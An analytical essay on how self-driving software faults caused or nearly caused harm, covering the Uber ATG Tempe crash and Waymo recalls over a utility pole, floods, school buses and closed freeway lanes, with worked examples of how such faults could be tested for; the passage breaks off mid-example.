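The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer to the right around her. But she was walking from left to right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out that a path planned around a stationary object could not avoid someone who kept moving.

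The car had slowed from 45 to 43 mph by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Erased tracking history

The ADS predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal, which the software assigned according to the object's class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. If the object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and started collecting new ones.

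The software also lost Herzberg's tracking history when lidar took over from radar. Radar had already estimated her speed, but the software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no known speed. In total, it lost her history at least seven times in four seconds.

That history would have been enough to predict the collision, whatever the software classified her as. She entered the lane to the left of the car about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 m away, and was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before impact. She crossed a lane 4.1 m wide in roughly 2.4 seconds, at about 1.7 m/s. Extending that movement in a straight line would have put her in front of the car.

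However, the lost history does not explain every wrong prediction. The classification stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact while Herzberg moved nearly 2 m sideways, yet the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It probably gave the goal more weight than her recorded movement, although the NTSB does not explain how the software combined the two.

Changes of classification are common, so a test can easily include them. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that classified 47 of 48 road users correctly, judged by the class it assigned each one for most of the tracking time. In at least one case, the class changed several times while the system was still working out the object's size. A test that counts only the most frequent class would score this system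 at 98% and miss the kind of change that activated the fault in Uber's software.

A more useful test would count each object's changes in class and check whether its predicted path jumps when the class changes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for a formal language for writing such requirements. A program could then search recorded data for violations, such as an object that changes class more than once in a second. Automation would also help after a failed test because there is so much data to examine. According to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, a driving system can generate more than 100 messages in a second, and one planning message can contain over a thousand numbers.

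Engineers might have found the fault without running the software. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019) argues that a decent hazard identification process, in which engineers systematically list the ways a design could cause harm, would have flagged it. He was writing with hindsight and from a press account, but the engineers would have needed to ask only the simple question of what happens to the prediction when the class changes.

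### Objects without a goal

The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software treated such an object's current position as fixed. It considered the object a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but "other" meant that the system had not identified the object, so it had no grounds for assuming that the object would not move.

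The software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not allow for jaywalking. It could still predict from their observed speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it continued to classify them as pedestrians. The software could classify a jaywalker as a pedestrian, although Ladkin understood from the press account that it had no class for jaywalkers.

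The NTSB states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. It does not explain how her location affected the classification.

Either fault could go unnoticed without the other. If the classification was stable, the software had the person's past movement and could often predict their path without a goal. Losing that history might also do no harm if the goal happened to be right. In Herzberg's case, the software kept changing its classification, and the goals it assigned her did not fit what she was doing.

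ATG's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. ATG did not correct the design in response. An operator who brakes for a jaywalker prevents a crash but can also hide the fault, unless someone later works out what the car would have done by itself.

ATG also knew about the hazard. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers and used motorized dummies as pedestrians on a closed course. A hazard review that compared the operators' training with the software's list of goals would have revealed the omission. ATG could also have used the dummies to test the ADS, by moving one across the road with a bicycle and letting the software respond without help. One run might not have produced the same sequence of classifications, so the test would have needed repeating at different speeds and angles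 and in different lighting.

After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended consistently requiring cars to pass track and offline tests before going on the road, and integrating risk management into all operations, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The wording suggests that ATG had not always required these tests.

### One second without braking

When the software finally predicted a collision, another part of the design prevented it from braking hard. ATG had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase (jerk) to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the software declared an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG called this "action suppression". The operator received no alert when it began.

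If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake up to its limits only when doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The braking limits determine how early the car had to recognize a hazard. At 19.8 m/s (about 44 mph), stopping involves two stages:

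- Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s to build up to its maximum. In that time, the car travels 25.4 m and slows to 14.9 m/s.
- Stopping from 14.9 m/s at maximum braking takes another 14.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.9 m.

The total is about 41 m, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. With a second of suppression first, the total is 61 m, or 3.1 seconds.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 m from the point of collision. When suppression ended, the car was less than 4 m away. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

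Even without suppression, the car could not have stopped in time within ATG's limits. If it had begun braking immediately, the same kind of calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the jerk limit at 20 m/s³, to which ATG later raised it. Suppression therefore accounts for only part of the lost braking, because the jerk limit also made braking build up slowly.

A correct prediction slightly earlier would have avoided the emergency. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could still have stopped within its limits.

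The definitions also imply that the software could almost never have used the option of braking to avoid a collision after suppression. This is an inference from the published design, not an NTSB finding. If the car could travel for one second without braking and then avoid the obstacle within its limits, it could already have avoided the obstacle within those limits when the software first detected the danger. The situation would then not have met the definition of an emergency.

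The option could be used only if something changed during the one-second suppression. For example, a car ahead might speed up, or the software might revise its estimate of a pedestrian's position. The inference also assumes that the software applied the same limits identically before and after suppression, which the published description suggests but does not prove.

Reviewers could have found this problem without running the software. A simple simulation could also have exposed it, by placing a stationary obstacle at different distances in front of a car travelling at 19.8 m/s. The car could stop for an obstacle 42 m away, but at 40 m the software would declare an emergency, wait for a second and then slow only gradually, so the car would hit the obstacle at nearly full speed.

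Early accounts oversimplified the design. In its 2018 coverage of the NTSB's preliminary findings, METRO Magazine reported Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes both the one-second suppression and the late alert.

### Why ATG suppressed braking

ATG was concerned that false alarms could cause crashes by making a car brake hard for no visible reason. Ladkin agrees, since other drivers would probably run into the back of the car. Before Tempe, ATG had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking, so these figures do not show whether false alarms were a major cause.

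The NTSB agrees that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable. It objects that ATG combined suppression with a design that did not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable. That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

### The operator and Volvo's braking system

ATG required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

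Until the autumn of 2017, ATG's cars carried a second person to monitor the system and take notes. ATG then gave both jobs to one operator, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events. ATG also had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer.

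The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off when the ADS was active. Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. Ladkin sees a good reason to switch off one of two overlapping safety systems, because engineers would otherwise have to analyse every way the two might interact. But the remaining system may handle some situations less well, as happened in Tempe.

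Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and, if the driver did not respond, braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. ATG's software recognized the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have begun braking, so automatic braking could still have made a large difference at that point.

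Volvo assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked at a constant speed. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, provides some independent support for the results. Thatcham used the same model of car at the same speed, with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

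The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber ATG was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family, according to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*

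Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, criticizes the NTSB for leaving the ADS out of the contributing factors. The NTSB does criticize the software elsewhere in its findings, but it regards failures as normal in a developmental system and therefore concentrates on the safeguards that should have contained them. This is a reasonable way to judge a test programme, but it puts less emphasis on the defects in the software. Those defects would have remained in the car even if an attentive operator had prevented Herzberg's death, as one probably would have.

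### Changes and re-simulation

ATG stopped road testing after the crash and resumed it in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then, it had changed the software in several ways:

- The ADS kept an object's past positions when its classification changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only reduce the severity of a collision.
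- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. At 19.8 m/s, this shortens the calculated stopping distance from 41 to 31 m.

ATG also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

ATG had shortened the suppression period gradually, testing the effects, before removing it. It reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. This is encouraging, but it does not show that suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because a slower car needs much less distance to stop and so can observe an object for longer before it has to brake hard.

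When the NTSB asked how these changes affected the system, ATG ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. ATG reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

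The result does not show which change made the difference, because the new version also included other modifications. The replay also did not test whether the software could predict Herzberg's path if it kept changing its classification of her, because the new version recognized her as a pedestrian early enough to brake. ATG would have needed a separate test that forced the classification to keep changing.

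## Waymo's utility pole and flooded road: hazards detected but underrated

ATG's test cars carried an operator who could brake before a software fault did harm. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs its cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so the software must handle most hazards by itself. When Waymo decides that a safety defect exists, it must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Despite the name, a recall usually just means that Waymo updates the software on its robotaxis, all of which it owns.

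Two of these reports concern cars that drove into hazards they had already detected, a utility pole in 2024 and flood water in 2026.

### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving to pick up a passenger in Phoenix, Arizona. Its route went through an alley lined on both sides with wooden telephone poles, according to *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024). The poles stood at road level rather than behind a kerb, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit a pole at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

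Waymo filed its account of the defect three weeks later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur if four conditions were all true:

1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
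4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The second condition implies that the car had detected the pole, since software cannot score an object it has not detected. In the report, Waymo does not define "damage score" or state whether the software had recognized the object as a pole.

The first condition points to a separate fault in the map data. Waymo says its map update ensures that the map includes a hard road edge near poles, as the company's own specifications require. The map of this alley evidently did not meet those specifications.

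Waymo estimated that all 672 recalled cars had the defect. They all used the same software and map, so any of them could have hit that pole, whereas a mechanical defect might affect only a few cars from a bad batch.

### How a damage score affects the path

The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, the road equivalent of a rover's hazard score.

The following example is invented and is not Waymo's formula. A car can pull over at the edge of an alley, where it is out of everyone's way, or stop a metre further out, where it partly blocks the alley. The planner computes

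cost = inconvenience + 50 × sum of the damage scores of objects in the path.

The inconvenience is 0 at the edge and 5 further out. A pole stands in the path to the edge, and its damage score should be 0.9.

| Situation | Cost of stopping at the edge | Cost of stopping further out | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole scored correctly at 0.9 | 50 × 0.9 = 45 | 5 | Avoids the pole |
| Pole scored 0.05, hard edge in the map | Not allowed | 5 | Avoids the pole |
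| Pole scored 0.05, bin scored 0.5 also in the path | 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 | 5 | Avoids both |
| Pole scored 0.05 but outside the path | 0 | 5 | Stops safely at the edge |
| Pole scored 0.05, nothing else to prevent a collision | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | 5 | Hits the pole |

The score is equally wrong in the last four rows, but the car hits the pole in only one of them. Any score below 0.1, not just one close to zero, gives the path through the pole the lower penalty.

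In this example, the bin protects the car by raising the penalty on the bad path, while the hard edge removes that path before the planner compares penalties, so the damage score no longer matters. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb. If the map marks that kerb as a hard edge, the software can underrate every pole on the street and the car will still avoid them. Waymo's cars may have passed many underrated poles this way, although the company has published no figures.

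The two faults could also mask each other, because a low score for a pole and an edge missing from the map did harm only in combination. The lost tracking history and the wrong goals in ATG's software had masked each other in much the same way.

Waymo corrected both the map and the software. It began producing map updates on the day of the crash, installed new software between 29 May and 3 June, and had the new map in every affected car by 6 June. Correcting only the map would have prevented another crash in this alley, but the software would still have assigned the low scores, and a car could have crashed at another place where the map was missing an edge.

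### Four conditions at once

Some made-up numbers show why ordinary driving is a slow way to find such a fault. Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 1 pullover out of 50, and that they are independent of each other. All four then hold together in

(1/50)⁴ = 1 in 6,250,000 pullovers.

A fleet that makes 10,000 pullovers a day would take 625 days on average to encounter the combination once. Even a very large test programme, with a million pullovers, would have only about a 15% chance of encountering it.

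The four conditions are probably not independent. A mapper is probably most likely to leave out a hard edge where a pole stands level with the road, with no kerb. Suppose 1 pullover in 1,000 takes place in an alley like the one in Phoenix, and each condition holds half the time there. Even if each condition holds in only 1 pullover out of 50 overall, the four coincide about once in 16,000 pullovers, roughly 390 times as often as if they were independent. The risk is also concentrated in the alleys, so a company that tests on wide streets and then expands into a district with alleys could meet the fault within days.

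A designed test is much quicker. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 32 if the two parts of the first condition are treated separately. Engineers could run all of them in a simulator or on a closed course. The low damage score takes extra work to produce because it comes from the software, not the surroundings. Engineers must either find an object that the software underrates or overwrite the score during the test. If they use a pole that the software scores correctly, the car will pass all 16 runs.

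Knowing which four factors to combine is harder. Before the crash, a test engineer could have listed dozens of things that vary between pullovers, such as rain, darkness, parked cars, slope and road width. Thirty such factors, each with two possible values, produce more than a billion combinations.

Engineers do not have to try every combination, however. If a simulator sets each of the 30 factors on or off at random, any particular four conditions will coincide in 1 run out of 16 on average. After 100 runs, the chance of having missed them is about 0.16%, provided none of the other 26 factors prevents the crash. Engineers can therefore find the dangerous combination without guessing it, but only if all four factors are on their list. If the simulator always generates maps that meet the specification, no hard edge is ever missing, and the car will not hit the pole however many runs they do.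 People who design a planner around a map may not think to test what happens when the map is wrong.

Engineers could also look for each fault separately, without needing the conditions to coincide. A utility pole is a solid object, so a low damage score for one is wrong. If the software underrates 1 pole in 50, a check of 1,000 poles from ordinary recorded drives would find about 20 low scores, even if no car had come close to a pole. A program could also search the map for permanent objects inside the road boundaries with no hard edge in front of them. Waymo does not state whether it ran either check before the crash.

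### Gates and chains

Eight days before the car hit the pole, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driving system, partly because of collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains. That investigation led to a separate recall of 1,212 vehicles, which Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

NHTSA cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to the way the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This explanation doesn't separate the two causes, so it is impossible to tell how many times the software detected the barrier but underrated it, as with the pole, and how many times it failed to detect a thin chain.

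This weakness was less hidden than the pole fault. Waymo writes that its internal safety processes had already identified it and that software improvements were in progress when the investigation began. Waymo released the version that became the remedy on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet on 26 December. The company says this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but does not claim that it eliminated them. Waymo decided on the recall only in May 2025, so a recall can come months after a company finds the fault.

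### Flood water on a 40 mph road

On the night of 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it off the road. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that the company spent most of that Friday recovering the car near Salado Creek.

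Waymo says that on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall for this defect covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. Unlike the pole, the water clearly affected the car's behaviour. The car slowed, so the detection had reached whatever part of the software sets the speed, but the response was too weak.

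Several faults could produce that response. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a planner compares stopping with driving slowly through the water. The penalty for driving on is the chance that the water is too deep multiplied by the harm of getting caught in it. The penalty for stopping is fixed, and it exists because another vehicle might run into the back of a car that stops on a fast road.

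| Values in the software | Chance water is too deep | Cost of getting caught | Cost of driving on | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 | Stop |
| Depth underestimated | 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 | Drive on slowly |
| Harm underestimated | 20% | 40 | 8 | 10 | Drive on slowly |
| Stopping penalized too heavily | 20% | 100 | 20 | 25 | Drive on slowly |

In each of the last three rows, an observer would see the car slow down and enter the water, but engineers would need to correct a different number. In the last row, the software assesses the flood correctly, and the fault is in how it sets priorities.

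Waymo does not explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. The software may have a stronger bias against stopping in fast traffic, or the longer stopping distance may make it harder to judge the water in time. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 m to stop from 40 mph and 21 m from 25 mph. On the faster road, the software therefore has to judge the water from more than twice as far away, where a camera sees its surface at a much shallower angle.

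Waymo's cars had trouble with water before the San Antonio crash. According to GovTech, another Waymo car got caught in high water in the same city about two weeks earlier. In Phoenix, cars carrying passengers had become stuck in floods, including during a storm the previous September, after which Waymo paused its service there for three days. The chronology in the recall report begins on 20 April and includes none of these incidents. They may have had other causes, but they would have given Waymo a reason to test how its cars responded to flooded roads.

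### Recall reports without a cause

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. It reads "NR", for "not reported", in the reports on the pole and on the gates and chains, and is empty in the flood report. The field for any warning before a failure is also unfilled in all three. This is consistent with silent failures, but an unfilled field is weak evidence of them.

Waymo has not published the score the pole received, the scale it was on or how the planner used it, so outsiders cannot work out which step went wrong, as they could from the data the NTSB published on the Tempe crash. Waymo says its new software improves the response to poles and pole-like permanent objects, which could mean that the company changed the scores, the planner or both. It calls the update "fully-validated" but does not describe the tests.

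The reports also do not show how long the faults existed. All three give 17 March 2022 as the start of production for the affected software. Three unrelated faults are unlikely to have entered the software on the same day, so the date probably marks the start of the product line covered by the recalls. If the low damage scores did go back that far, 26 months passed before they led to a reported crash.

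NHTSA's letter acknowledging the pole recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), replaces the four conditions with the statement that the system "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object". An engineer at another company who read only the letter might test whether a car avoids poles, and a car with Waymo's fault would pass that test on a street with a correctly mapped kerb.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

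Waymo responded to the San Antonio incident the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude situations with a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is approved to drive itself. The restrictions resemble the keep-out zones that planners draw for a Mars rover. Waymo mentioned no change to what a car does once it reaches the water when it described them.

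Waymo called this an interim remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it had a final remedy. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Traffic Technology Today, but it does not appear to have filed a description of them by early December 2026. It did describe a software remedy for a later recall, over freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

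Restrictions of this kind work only if the company knows in time where the floods will be. On 20 May, a month after they took effect, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It added that these alerts were only one of its inputs, and that "a handful" of other cars had been held up but only one needed recovery. Weather-based restrictions would presumably not help with flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main, and the company did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to such flooding.

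AJC journalist Rachael Knudsen was in a Waymo car that afternoon, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car got stuck in water three times, and twice a customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely. On one road it entered the water at normal speed, by her account, and under a bridge it took the right lane although cars in the shallower left lane were getting through. If she was right about the speed, this failure differed from the one in the recall report, in which the car slows down. The software may not have detected the water at all, though a passenger could not tell whether it had missed the water or detected it and continued.

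Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin after the storms, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Service in San Antonio was still suspended when it resumed in Atlanta the following week, AJC (2026) reported.

Safety researcher Phil Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists the floods among three problems for which Waymo tried a quick fix and then had further incidents. The Atlanta incident supports his criticism, because a car drove into a flood there while the restrictions were in place. The restrictions may have kept other cars out of deep water, but there is no way to count floods that a car never reached.

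In San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo's cars mostly had the opposite problem. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water coming up through manholes, blocking one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo had followed the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the Oak Street incident, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The same register lists a second car as disabled at another junction.

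Stopping was safer for the Oak Street car than driving into the water, but it left the car in the way of the traffic behind it. Perseverance's engineers faced a similar compromise between dangerous ground and needless stops, but a stationary rover is not in anybody's way. Waymo's recall applied only to higher-speed roads, and its cars may always have stopped for water on slower city streets, so the Oak Street stop does not necessarily mean that Waymo had made its software more cautious since April.

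## Waymo's school buses and closed freeways: faults exposed by updates and conflicting priorities

Waymo's cars hit the pole and drove into the flood because the software responded too weakly to a physical obstacle. In two other groups of incidents, one reasonable aim seems to have overridden a more important one. Some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on to avoid holding it up. Others drove into closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says was partly because they were avoiding something else.

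### Cars that drove on past school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. They must stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds the arm away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

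Waymo had designed its cars to move if they were in the way of "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

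| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | A car receives the first of 12 citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule |
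| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet |
| 14 November | A car receives the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

Waymo reports no collisions from this behaviour.

The fault appeared within days of the wide deployment because the fleet was so large. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. A test programme of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing one, although the cars may also have passed stopped buses without being cited.

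NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report from Atlanta, also about 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. This may not be the same incident as the first in Waymo's chronology, which Waymo's own monitoring found and in which the car slowed but did not stop. The car's position in Atlanta suggests how the feature could go wrong, because a car stopped across the front of a bus will block it when it is ready to leave.

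### How an update can activate an old fault

The August release changed the software's predictions, but the more basic fault was in the older feature, which could prioritize clearing the way for a school bus over staying stopped while it loaded. These two aims did not conflict as long as the software never predicted that a loading bus was about to leave, so the fault stayed dormant.

Suppose, for example, that a car moves out of the way whenever it estimates more than a 50% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle.

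| Software | Situation | Estimated chance of blocking the bus | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | School bus loading | 10% | Stays |
| After the update | School bus loading | 60% | Drives on |
| After the hotfix | School bus loading | 60% | Stays, because the stop arm now takes precedence |
| After the hotfix | City bus trying to pull out | 80% | Moves out of the way |

The rule is the same in the first two rows. Only its input has changed.

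The new predictions could even be better on average. Suppose the old software mispredicted 400 out of 10,000 encounters with buses, none of them with a loading school bus, and the new software mispredicts 300, including 50 with a loading school bus. A test of the prediction component alone would show 25% fewer errors, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the danger.

Engineers use regression testing, which repeats old tests after every change, to catch problems of this kind. Waymo's cars usually did stop or slow down for school buses, so they would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped. To expose the fault, a test would have to continue until the bus folded its stop arm, and the simulated bus would have to behave realistically enough to produce the mistaken prediction.

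According to the recall report, Waymo's hotfix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stationary for a school bus. The report does not mention any change to the predictions. Going back to the old prediction method would have stopped the violations, but it would have left the fault in the priority feature, where a later update could activate it.

### Violations after the hotfix

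Cars continued to pass school buses after the hotfix, but it is unclear how many of the later incidents had the same cause.

Topka (2025), in the NHTSA email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, cites 19 violations that the Austin school district documented and asks Waymo whether it planned a recall. The district said five occurred in November, after Waymo reported updating the software. In one incident, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. The district wrote its letter on 20 November, three days after the hotfix reached the last car, so some of the cars in the five November incidents may not have had it.

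Later incidents clearly came after the installation. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported another on 25 March.

In at least one of these incidents, the car acted on wrong information about the bus, so ranking its priorities correctly would not have helped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended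 stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Even before that incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked about the role of remote assistance. It also asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate a rate of violations. For each incident, it requests video, the car's planned path, and its predictions for other road users. Those records could show whether the prediction or the plan was wrong.

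In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether the recall had corrected the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the hotfix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the agency was still trying to determine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the hotfix failed, and reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March.

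The available numbers are not enough to tell whether the hotfix worked. Austin documented 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and only four more in the next two months, which included the winter holidays. That suggests an improvement in one city. NHTSA found that most incidents happened after the hotfix, but the weekly rate could still have dropped, because the period after the hotfix was probably longer than the period before. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

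Waymo probably had more than one fault to correct. Its engineers began their October analysis because such events had become more frequent, which implies that the cars sometimes passed school buses before the August release as well. Waymo later worked with the Austin district to record buses' light patterns, so recognizing the signals may have been part of the remaining problem. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes and criticizes a statement in which the company said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Koopman counts at least two failed attempts to fix the problem.

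### Thirteen entries into closed freeway areas

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. The following spring, its cars entered closed parts of freeways 13 times, as the company reported to NHTSA in recall 26E035, which covered 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones planned by road authorities six times in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo says the cars did not recognize the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

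The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The cars drove between cones marking the adjacent lane as closed and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritized avoiding "other freeway hazards" "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. The company stopped freeway driving again the next day.

The entries came in clusters, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

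### Wrong ranking or missed closure

Waymo's "and/or" covers two different faults. A car that recognizes a closure but drives in to avoid something else has failed to act on a hazard it perceived. If the car does not recognize the closure, the fault is in perception, and the planner may have worked correctly.

Waymo says the six Phoenix entries belong to the second kind. Any of the seven Bay Area entries could be of either kind, so wrong ranking played a part in at most seven of the 13, but Waymo has not given the number.

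The Bay Area cars drove between the cones, so they had probably detected the cones as objects to avoid. But they may not have recognized that the cones together closed a lane.

Another invented example shows why the difference matters for the repair. A car is travelling beside a closed lane when the traffic ahead brakes hard. It can brake in its own lane, which carries a penalty of 15 for the risk of being hit from behind, or swerve between the cones into the closed lane, which should carry a penalty of 40.

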